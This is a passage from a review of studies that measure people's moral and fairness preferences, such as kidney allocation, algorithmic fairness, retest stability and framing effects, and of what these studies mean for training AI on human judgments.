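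The design may have contributed to the small weight on the gap, because respondents had to subtract one rate from the other to find it. But Bansak and Paulson found that people who took longer over the survey or had a college degree did not give the gap more weight. Respondents did still care about race, since they penalised errors against minority defendants more than errors against white ones. This was especially true of Democrats and non-white respondents. Someone worried about discrimination might reasonably look at how many innocent minority defendants go to jail without working out the gap.

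When a human competed with an algorithm, people chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often in the jail scenario (about 54% to 46%) and 4.3 points more often in the loan scenario, even though the error rates came from the same distributions. In the jail scenario, a crime rate about 8 points lower for the algorithm was enough to offset this advantage. But the average combines groups with opposite preferences. About a third of respondents in the jail scenario believed that real algorithms are both fairer than judges and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Those who believed the opposite chose the judge 63% of the time.

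### Asking for the weights directly

An evaluator can also ask people to weight the criteria themselves, as in the multi-actor method, which removes the need to fit a model. This works only if people know what drives their choices, and Bansak and Paulson's results give some reason to doubt that they do.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. In three of its studies, each with about 300 recruits, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.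 Both correlations for homes are above the range of 0.40 to 0.70 that *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives as typical of earlier research comparing weights from different methods, and the correlation for films is within it.

The participants had just made 100 choices, though, so they had plenty of recent behaviour to recall, unlike someone who has never chosen between two kidney patients. About half of the people in the studies of homes also relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) when those people were excluded. And people may be more candid about how much they care about kitchens than about how much a patient's criminal record sways them.

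Only 40% of participants across the studies used a full weighted sum. The others used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. An evaluator who applies a weighted sum to those people's answers may select an option they would have rejected, even if they reported their weights accurately.

Stated weights are also hard to interpret without a range. A person asked whether years of life matter more than dependents needs to know whether the patients differ by 2 years or by 20. With the weights in the earlier example, 2 years count for less than one dependent and 20 years count for more than six. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, many people said that weighting features was closest to their own strategy, but they could say only which features mattered more, not their precise weights.

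### Listening to people decide

Interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which people talk through a task while they do it, produce transcripts. Researchers label the passages by theme and look for patterns. This takes far longer than counting clicks, and the samples are usually too small to show how common a view is, but the transcripts contain people's reasons for their views.

Keswani and colleagues asked interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. Each person said which patient features should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained why. The researchers designed the first pair so that two features the person had just called relevant favoured different patients.

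Some interviewees cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. One explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Suppose that, for this person, having dependents adds 0.6 to a patient's score, however many there are. A model with a fixed weight of 0.30 per dependent would underestimate this person's chance of choosing a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, predicting 57% when the true figure is 65%. It would overestimate the chance of choosing a patient with three dependents over a patient with one, predicting 65% when the true figure is 50%.

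For others, the weight of one feature depended on another. Two people thought child dependents should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign that the children were too. Some simply counted the points in each patient's favour. Several decided hard cases on a single feature, but not always the same one. On one pair, a person who looked at years of life chose Patient B, while another who looked at waiting time chose Patient A.

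People can also give a factor the same weight for different reasons. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney. Others thought patients should answer for their past behaviour. A survey would find a negative weight on drinking for both groups, but the groups would probably disagree about a patient who drank for years and then stopped. A hospital writing a rule about alcohol would need to know which reason people had in mind.

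A model can include some of these habits. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models each decision in two steps. The model first edits each feature by a rule learned from the person's choices. The rule might ignore the feature, reduce it to yes or no, or shrink the difference between large values, and it can depend on the value of another feature. The model then combines the edited features, either with the Bradley-Terry formula or by counting how many features favour each patient.

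This approach predicted people's kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models did, and it produced rules that a person could read and correct, which is an advantage if the aim is to represent someone's judgment. But models with different rules can predict about equally well, so accurate prediction is only weak evidence that a model has captured the person's reasons.

### A two-hour fairness assessment

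Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 30 people without AI expertise, mostly in their twenties and thirties, to assess the fairness of software that rates applicants' credit as good or bad. Specialists usually do this work. In individual, in-person sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose and ranked the features that the software should not discriminate on. They then picked a measure of fairness for each feature, set the largest amount of unfairness they would accept, and could revise their ranking at the end.

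The analysis covered 26 people. Specialists who use the same data often check only age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Each participant chose about six features, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. More than half included whether the applicant had registered a telephone, which one of them called "nonsense" as a basis for judging credit. A conjoint survey built around the specialists' three features would have missed these other features.

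Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different features. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which tests whether an applicant's rating would stay the same if only that feature changed. They also devised their own measures, usually by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, which compares the share of good ratings across groups and is among the measures specialists use most.

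The participants set strict limits. For counterfactual fairness by age, for example, they accepted 6% unfairness on average, whereas specialists often allow 10% or 20%. Bansak and Paulson found that fairness counts for little, but their conjoint survey set a very different task. In the credit study, people could set a strict limit without giving up any accuracy, so it is better evidence of what they regard as unfair. The conjoint survey is better evidence of what people would sacrifice to avoid unfairness, because choosing a smaller gap could mean accepting more crime or more wrongful detentions.

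Ten participants changed their ranking after working with the measures, usually by moving one feature near the top. This suggests they were still forming their preferences during the session. A questionnaire that collected only the initial ranking would have missed the change.

Even a long, open session can limit which answers count. Luo and colleagues left out of the analysis four people who thought a fair system should use the features that show whether someone can repay a loan, and who were less interested in comparing outcomes between groups. Leaving them out made sense for a study of how people assess outcomes, but they made up more than a tenth of the recruits and had, in effect, disagreed with the question.

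### Preference languages

Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, call the format in which people must state their wishes a preference language. It consists of a set of options or features and a way to rank, compare or weight them. They studied two Californian school districts where families rank the schools they want and an algorithm assigns the places. The study draws on 27 interviews with parents and with staff who help families apply.

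Expressiveness is the range of needs that people can communicate, and the same format can be more expressive for some people than for others. Parents in Oakland can rank up to six schools, but they can't give their reasons in the ranking. A family without a car may leave out a well-funded school because their child couldn't get there. The district might conclude that the family had never heard of the school and send them a brochure instead of providing a bus. For some families, none of the schools may be suitable, and they can't express that in a ranking either.

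Working out a preference and putting it into the required form takes time and effort. One single mother took a week-long class to learn how to apply and what to look for in a school. Parents who can't take time off work for school tours find it harder to produce a list that reflects what they want. Robertson and colleagues point out that people may fall back on stereotypes or error-prone shortcuts when a format is too demanding. More expressive formats often take more time and effort. A pairwise comparison takes seconds, while nine participants in the credit study said that understanding the fairness measures took considerable time and effort.

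Collectivism is the extent to which combining individual preferences can achieve a shared goal. Many of the parents supported racially and economically mixed schools, but on the form they could say only where they wanted to send their own child. If families' choices are segregated, an algorithm that gives everyone their first choice will produce segregated schools.

The kidney surveys avoid part of this problem, since respondents say how to treat other people. But respondents judge only two patients at a time. Suppose most people lean slightly towards the patient with more years to gain, as in the 55% example. If a hospital followed the majority in every case, the younger patient would nearly always get the kidney, and many older patients might never receive one. Respondents who would object to that result cannot say so, because no question shows it to them. Some researchers instead ask people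 to compare whole allocation policies by their overall effects. These questions are harder to answer, and Robertson and colleagues expect people will still disagree about which shared goals to pursue.

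## Asking the same people again

Someone who gives the kidney to Patient A on Monday may give it to Patient B on Wednesday. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people the same question on both days, which they call a retest. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI developers who train chatbots on people's ratings do this too, because answers that vary widely between sessions may come from people with no opinion on the question.

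### Designing a retest

People who recognise a question may repeat their old answer because they remember it or want to seem consistent, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. Boerstler and colleagues therefore hid their repeated questions among others. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, two were attention checks, and most of the rest were random. Each time they repeated a pair, they shuffled the order of the features and sometimes swapped which patient was on the left. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked about only six moral dilemmas, too few to hide a repeat among, so they changed the characters' names between sessions.

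Shuffling makes the results harder to interpret. If someone picks a different patient on Wednesday, the cause may be the two days that have passed or the new layout, so the kidney studies measure a mixture of temporal and contextual stability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed each person the dilemmas in the same order in the first two sessions. This mostly avoids the problem but may have made the dilemmas easier to remember.

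Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' checks, a patient would lose a decade of life by getting the kidney. The researchers threw out every session in which a participant failed a check. But people who pass such checks can still give unstable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were. They gave identical responses the top score 31 times out of 32. When they saw 24 ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they gave the same overall similarity rating only 16 times, though the other ratings changed by no more than one point.

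Researchers also have to choose the gap between sessions. After an hour, people may remember what they said, and after a year, they may have good reasons to say something else. The main retests of moral judgments used gaps of about a day to a week:

| Survey | Recruited | Analysed | Sessions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 461 | 288 | 2 | 6 to 8 days |
| Kidney patients with four features | 30 | 19 | up to 10 | weekdays over two weeks |
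| Kidney patients with five features | 82 | 52 | up to 10 | weekdays over two weeks |
| Kidney patients with eight features | 1,410 | 404 | 3 to 5 | about 45 hours |

Many people dropped out or failed the attention checks. In the largest survey, by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 people completed all five sessions. Those who keep coming back for a 22-minute survey are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the retests may make the public look more stable than it is. Keswani and colleagues could have partly tested this, because even people who left after one session had answered each repeated pair twice, but they report results only for those who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They also removed unusually slow answers, which may have made people look more stable too, since slower answers tended to be less stable.

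### Three measures of stability

Psychologists usually report test-retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. If person i scores xᵢ the first time and yᵢ the second time, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation is 1 if the second scores rise exactly in line with the first, and about 0 if the first scores don't help to predict the second. Psychologists often accept anything above 0.70, but this is a convention. The correlation can be 1 even when every answer has changed, for example if everyone's rating goes up by one point. And if nearly everyone gives the same answer to begin with, it can be low even though few people change their ratings.

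For a choice between two options, the kidney researchers used response stability instead:

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent option / times they saw the pair

Someone who chooses Patient A 8 out of the 10 times they see the same question has a response stability of 0.80. The other 20% of their answers differ from their usual choice, and Keswani and colleagues call this share response instability.

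Response stability can't fall below 0.50, but people who answer at random will usually score higher, because their answers tend to favour one patient by chance. They will score 0.66 on average if they see a pair six times, and 0.62 if they see it ten times. Guessing therefore produces an instability of about 34% to 38% rather than 50%, so an instability of 20% is closer to guessing than it sounds.

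Response stability covers only the repeated pairs. To see whether a person's whole way of deciding has changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 answers. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions agreed. Two models that choose at random will agree about half the time, so the researchers corrected for chance:

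model stability = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models agree on 80% of the pairs, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Model stability is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the models' agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Chance corrections like this one can give strange results when nearly all the answers are the same. In an example from *ragR* (2026), which describes software for testing AI systems that answer questions from documents, two annotators checked whether 30 statements were supported and disagreed about only one. But one of them had marked every statement as supported, so the agreement expected by chance was 29 out of 30, the same as the observed agreement, and the corrected score was 0. This shouldn't matter much in the kidney survey. Its test pairs are random, so a model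 will usually choose the patient on each side about half the time.

A bigger problem is that 60 answers are few for estimating the weights of eight features. Two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, so a model stability below 1 doesn't prove that the person changed.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited people in the United States and Britain, mostly the latter, and gave them six dilemmas in which someone could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should do it, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 as the neutral midpoint. The table shows how the 288 people in the analysis changed their ratings 6 to 8 days later:

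| Dilemma | Correlation | Changed their rating | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, and about one in seven crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These switches averaged 3.56 points, so most were more than a small slip from 3 to 5. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

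The transplant dilemma shows the value of reporting more than the correlation. Its answers changed the least by both of the other measures, yet its correlation was the second lowest, probably because most people gave similar answers and there was little variation to correlate. An evaluator who looked only at the correlations would have called it one of the least stable questions.

The switches were also spread across many participants. Just over half (54%) switched sides on at least one dilemma, and most of those who did switched on only one.

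Dilemmas like these are designed to be hard, so people's answers might be less stable than on other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign of this when they compared their results with earlier retests. A questionnaire about general moral principles, for example, had retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another. They also point out that Helzer and colleagues had found the same overall correlation of 0.66 for dilemmas. But Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, which should be more stable than a single answer, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

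### Did people change their minds for a reason?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days and analysed the answers of 241 people. They wanted to know whether people had changed their judgments because they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone.

People who had switched sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again between the second and third, though changes made for a reason should usually last. People who did well on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were also not clearly more likely to change their judgments.

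The researchers also asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Almost half said they had, and 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. This 16% accounted for 17% of the changed ratings and 19% of the switches between the first two sessions, so their responses changed about as often as everyone else's.

This is fairly good evidence that reasons explain only a small part of the instability. It isn't conclusive, because people are often wrong about why they changed their mind, and one of the tests of reflective thinking was unreliable. Answers became slightly more stable between the second and third sessions, when 12% switched sides and the correlation was 0.74. People may have been settling on a view or starting to remember their answers.

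### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs of patients, three meant to get the same choice from almost everyone and three meant to divide people.

Participants almost always gave the same answer on the uncontroversial pairs. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average. The standard deviations were 14 to 15 percentage points, about as large as the averages. Since the rate can't fall below 0%, some people must have almost never departed from their usual answer while others did so often.

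These results indicate that people split on the controversial pairs mainly because they disagreed with each other, rather than because they were choosing almost at random. If everyone had been guessing, the average deviation would have been around 40% for pairs shown ten to twenty times. The actual figure was less than half of that, so most people leaned clearly one way.

Careless clicks probably explain few of the deviations. In the larger of the two studies, participants saw a window after each choice where they could confirm it or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs. However, someone clicking through quickly could have confirmed a mistake without noticing.

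### A larger survey of 404 people

Boerstler and colleagues' samples were small, so Keswani and colleagues ran a similar survey with 404 people in the analysis. They showed six pairs twice in every session and varied how hard the pairs were. The easiest pairs had one feature in favour of one patient and seven in favour of the other, while the hardest had four on each side. Here is one pair of each kind:

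| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | morbidly obese | normal | normal | underweight |
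| Chance of rejection | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

On average, participants deviated from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were clearly more stable on the easy pairs.

Keswani and colleagues also estimated how difficult each pair was for each person. They fitted Bradley-Terry weights to the person's other answers, then calculated how far one patient led the other. Response stability fell by about 4 percentage points for every point the lead shrank. Stability was also lower for people who spread their attention over many features.

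Part of the link with estimated difficulty may be an artefact, because someone who answers erratically will get small fitted weights, and small weights make every pair look close. The comparison between easy and hard pairs does not have this flaw, because the researchers chose those pairs in advance. An evaluator who can repeat only a few questions should repeat the close ones, since a retest of easy questions would make people look more stable than they are on hard ones.

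The models fitted to each session also tended to agree less when the gap between sessions was longer. Estimation error alone would not produce this pattern, so some people probably changed how they decided. But the correlation between gap length and agreement was only −0.12, so the length of the gap explains very little of the difference between models.

### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability, which gave four groups:

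| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

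The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models show that answers can change even when priorities don't. Someone who weighs many features will find many pairs close, and small influences can change a close decision. The 153 people with unstable answers and unstable models are harder to interpret. They answered faster than the group of 55, so some may have decided hastily.

"Stable" and "unstable" are relative terms here. A median split puts about half the people on each side, however consistent the group is overall, so the table does not show that half the public has unstable preferences.

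People who gave stable answers also did not necessarily describe their own decisions well. Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Their reports differed most from the fitted models in the two groups with stable answers, apparently because these people relied on a few features but named several more. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

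### Predicting people who change their answers

Keswani and colleagues tested how instability affects software trained on such answers. They trained two kinds of neural network on each person's choices and tested them on choices held back from training. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was smallest for the pooled model, but only because that model did worse than the individual models for every group.

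Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone deviates from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. A high error rate for such a person doesn't show that the model misrepresents their preferences.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the error grew with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons, but slowly. For this group's models trained on the first session, the published coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training would add about 3 percentage points to an error rate of roughly 25%. Over these few days, a model's accuracy depended much more on whose answers it was predicting than on how old its training data was.

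### Deviations and changed answers

A study that reports 10% instability and a study in which 18% of answers change between two sessions may have found the same level of instability, because the first figure compares each answer with the person's usual answer and the second compares two single answers.

Suppose someone deviates from their usual answer with probability e, independently each time. Two of their answers will differ if exactly one of them is a deviation. The chance that only the first is a deviation is e(1 − e), and the chance that only the second is one is the same, so:

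chance that two answers differ = 2e(1 − e)

| Deviation from the usual answer | Two answers differ |
|---|---|
| 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |

In Keswani and colleagues' kidney survey, instability of 6% to 20% would therefore mean that 11% to 32% of answers differ between two showings. In the moral dilemmas, 14% of ratings switched sides, which corresponds to instability of about 8%, near the low end of the survey's 6% to 20%. The comparison is rough because the dilemmas had a neutral midpoint and the survey did not.

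The formula also assumes that everyone deviates equally often. If half the people never deviate and the other half do so 20% of the time, the average deviation is still 10%, but only 16% of answers will differ. The formula also fails for someone who changes their mind once and sticks to it, because response stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A person who chooses Patient A in the first five sessions and Patient B in the last five has the lowest possible response stability, 0.50, despite changing their answer only once. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could count the changes directly.

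### A small retest of chatbot preferences

Developers often ask people which of two chatbot responses they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of such choices. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one that used stored information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

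Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. According to the formula, the 32% mismatch rate is equivalent to the 20% instability on the hardest kidney pairs. Some of the mismatches may be mild, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

People who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%), while those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59%). The researchers then tested their prediction model only on the stronger preferences. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, and the kidney results also suggest this, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance with so few comparisons from only ten people.

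Their model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, which they describe as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%. This comparison may make the model look closer to the limit on accuracy than it is. If people's answers differ 26% of the time when they are asked again, the formula implies that they depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time, so a model that knew everyone's usual answer could be right about 85% of the time. The limit would be as low as 74% only if people answered some questions with perfect consistency and the rest at random.

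### Lay people, invented patients and a few days

All the main retests used members of the public. Transplant doctors may give more stable answers, because they have more practice and work under established rules. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are cautious about assuming that expertise helps, since other studies have found that irrelevant influences affect moral philosophers' judgments as well as lay people's.

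Participants might also have thought harder, and so answered more consistently, if a real patient had been waiting. But in Keswani and colleagues' survey, longer deliberation was associated with slightly less stable answers. This may be because people take longer over difficult pairs, so it doesn't show that thinking harder makes answers less stable. It does suggest that people won't necessarily repeat an answer they gave slowly and carefully.

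The biggest gap in the evidence is how preferences change over long periods. Keswani and colleagues' five sessions took just over eight days on average, and two-thirds of the people in the analysis did not complete all five. Some public-planning workshops have returned to the same participants over several months, but hospitals and public agencies may use an allocation system for years. In that time, people can become ill, have children or watch a relative wait for a kidney. Keswani and colleagues expect preferences to change more over longer periods, but nobody can tell how much more from answers given two days apart.

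## Changing the context while the person stays the same

Researchers can test whether a preference is stable across contexts by changing a detail that should not matter, rather than repeating the question on another day. For example, they can ask which of two kidney patients to turn away instead of which to treat. If the new wording changes who would get treatment, the person's choice depends on something they would probably not defend as a reason.

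### What a comparison of two groups can miss

Most researchers have given each version of the question to a different group. Suppose 50 out of 100 people give the kidney to Patient A. The researchers then ask another 100 people which patient to turn away, and 60 turn away Patient B, which leaves the kidney for A. Leaving chance aside, the new wording has raised support for A by 10 points, but very different numbers of people could be responsible:

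| | Switching one way | Switching both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Would switch from B to A | 10 | 30 |
| Would switch from A to B | 0 | 20 |
| Net gain for A | 10 | 10 |
| Answer depends on the wording | 10 | 50 |

If 30 people switched in each direction, the two groups would give identical results and the wording would look harmless.

Researchers must ask the same people both versions to find out whose answers change. As in a retest, people may recognise the question, and some would change their answers even if the question stayed the same. A good test therefore includes a comparison group that sees one version twice.

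Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that all earlier experiments on moral framing had compared different groups of people, and that such comparisons cannot show how far framing affects people's judgments. They tested four types of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

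The group comparisons show a modest average effect. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, in which researchers described the same facts in positive or negative terms. The groups differed by 0.50 standard deviations, or by 0.22 after a correction for journals' preference for striking results. With a difference of 0.22, the average person in one group gives a higher rating than about 59% of the other group, compared with 50% if framing had no effect. As the table shows, many people can change their answers even when the average effect is small.

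### Which changes should not matter

Researchers should decide which changes in context ought to affect people's judgments before they see the results, since almost any shift in judgment can be made to look reasonable afterwards. The order of the questions seems clearly irrelevant, yet people judge a pair of dilemmas differently depending on which comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that professional philosophers were just as susceptible as other people, even when they had to wait before answering. Order may still be relevant in some cases, because the first dilemma may remind someone of a consideration they would otherwise have missed in the second.

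Wording is harder to classify. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 situations by answering a question that used one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Some of the difference may simply show that people read the question carefully, because these words have different meanings. For example, someone who breaks a promise through an honest mistake may have done something wrong without deserving blame.

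Adding an option that nobody wants usually should not affect the choice between the others. Suppose a third kidney patient resembles Patient A but is slightly worse on every feature. This patient gives no reason to prefer A to B, but may make A look better by comparison. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that adding such an option can change the ethical choices of the same participants.

Other changes give people good reasons to answer differently. Someone might count age when allocating kidneys but not housing, and might accept a rough rule for a minor benefit but want a more careful one when lives are at stake. New information can also justify a new answer, as when someone learns that a patient has stopped drinking.

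### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should give the same result. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 people in which this principle failed. Participants judged two actions: killing one person directly to save many others, and killing one person indirectly to save a few.

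The figures below come from *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a poster that reports an earlier set of five studies. In a choice task, participants said whether it was more right to kill directly and save 100 people or to kill indirectly and save 5. In a rating task, they scored both actions. In a matching task, they filled in a missing number so that the two actions were equally right. Someone who writes that a direct killing would need to save 40 people to match an indirect killing that saves 5 has implied that a direct killing that saves 100 would be more right than the indirect one.

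| Participants | Choice or rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 97 people in total | 60% (choice) | 92% |
| Two groups, 93 people in total | 53% (rating) | 93% |
| The same 134 students, about two weeks apart | 53% (either task) | 86% |

*Average share of pairs in which participants favoured the direct killing that saves 100*

The last row is the most informative. Random changes over two weeks would have gone in both directions, so they could hardly have moved the average from 53% to 86%. At least a third of the students' verdicts must have differed between the tasks.

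Part of the gap may come from the matching task's assumption that some number would make the two actions equal. Someone who thinks no number could justify a direct killing can only express this by writing down a huge one, and may not think to do so. Their answer would then misrepresent a firm view that may be quite stable.

Answers also depended on whether people saw the actions together. In the poster's study of 305 people, those who judged only one kind of action rated the indirect killing 1.32 and the direct killing 0.13, with higher numbers meaning more right. Those who saw both on one page rated them 0.50 and 0.59. The order reversed, but the second gap is so small that it is safer to say the difference disappeared. The 2024 paper also reports the reversal among people who judged the actions both separately and together.

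Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found similar effects in a more practical setting. Across three studies, they asked 500 people to weigh a more effective treatment against one that gave a better quality of life. Effectiveness counted for more in matching tasks than in choices or ratings, including when the same people did both. A hospital could therefore get a different view of the public's priorities if it used a matching task, which asks for a number, instead of a choice.

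### Letting people compare their own answers

Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot. If so, letting people reconsider may help. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a 6-point scale. In the first round, they rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs. This is less serious than it sounds, because even a one-point difference counted as inconsistent, and about half of the ratings in the retest of moral dilemmas changed even though the dilemmas stayed the same.

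Everyone then judged the cases again. Inconsistency fell by 23% on average among people who saw the cases one at a time, and by 38% among those who saw each pair on one screen. A third group also saw their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent. Their inconsistency fell by 48%, but the difference from the second group was not statistically significant. Many inconsistencies remained, including some that participants had acknowledged.

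Showing cases together is an easy way to improve a survey, but people who each answer consistently can still disagree with one another. Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) studied two dilemmas that people usually judge differently, apparently because the harm is intended in one and a side effect in the other. When participants considered both together, they stopped making this distinction. Some approved of acting in both cases and others rejected it in both, so individuals became more consistent while the group may have become more polarised.

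### Housing, tuition and ventilators

*Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) varied both the setting and the wording in a conjoint survey of 747 people in the United States. Respondents made ten choices, each between two fictional people who differed in age, criminal history, number of children and other attributes. The service was housing, help with college tuition, a life-saving COVID-19 device or treatment, or relief from mild COVID-19 pain. Some respondents decided who should receive the service, and others decided who should lose it. The question was either which outcome was "most fair" or whom they would choose.

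The service being allocated strongly affected how respondents weighed age. They favoured 70-year-olds for housing and pain relief but disfavoured them for tuition and life-saving care. They chose a 70-year-old candidate for tuition only about 40% of the time. This pattern could reflect a single, coherent view that nobody should suffer pain or homelessness in old age, but that younger people have more to gain from education or survival. The change in the weight of age is therefore poor evidence of unstable preferences, though it does give evaluators good reason not to apply weights from a housing survey to software that allocates ventilators.

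Wording made less difference. Hannan and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the wording changed how respondents used the attributes, and three were statistically significant, all for the two less critical services. Only one, on giving tuition help versus taking it away, would remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests. But each respondent saw only one version of the question, so opposite effects on different people could have cancelled out.

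Some of the changes also went beyond wording. For life-saving care, respondents either gave someone a new treatment or took a ventilator away from someone. Many people think withholding care differs morally from withdrawing it, so they could reasonably have answered differently.

Respondents held criminal history against people in all four services and largely ignored race. Hannan and colleagues warn against building these preferences into software without further thought. Racial inequality in the American justice system affects who has a criminal record, so a rule that never mentions race could still disadvantage Black applicants.

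### Reminders of injustice

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested whether information about past injustice changes people's judgments. They ran one experiment on hiring and one on bail, with 1,193 people in the United States. Each participant judged one algorithm, described as favouring historically marginalised groups (affirmative), favouring privileged groups (discriminatory) or treating everyone equally (fair). A fourth description did not specify how the algorithm treated different groups.

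Before this, some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination and rated how fair hiring or bail decisions are. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither. Lima and colleagues expected both kinds of prompt to increase support for affirmative algorithms. Neither had a significant effect on judgments of fairness, trust, objectivity or support in either experiment.

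The description of the affirmative algorithm may be partly responsible, because it said that the algorithm favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination. Everyone who judged that algorithm had therefore read a reminder of injustice, whichever group they were in. The longer text could also have persuaded some people and annoyed others, which a comparison of averages would miss. The results are a reason to doubt that a short, impersonal text will change opinions much, but they do not show that information about injustice affects no one.

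Opinions of the affirmative algorithm depended on the setting and on who was judging. Participants rated it above the discriminatory algorithm for hiring, but rated the two about equally for bail. Liberals rated the affirmative hiring algorithm as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it as poorly as the discriminatory one. For bail, the clearest division was by race, with non-white participants more favourable than white ones. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different ideas of who is marginalised. Because different people took part in the two experiments, the results don't show how many individuals would accept such an algorithm for hiring but reject it for bail.

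### Passing and failing

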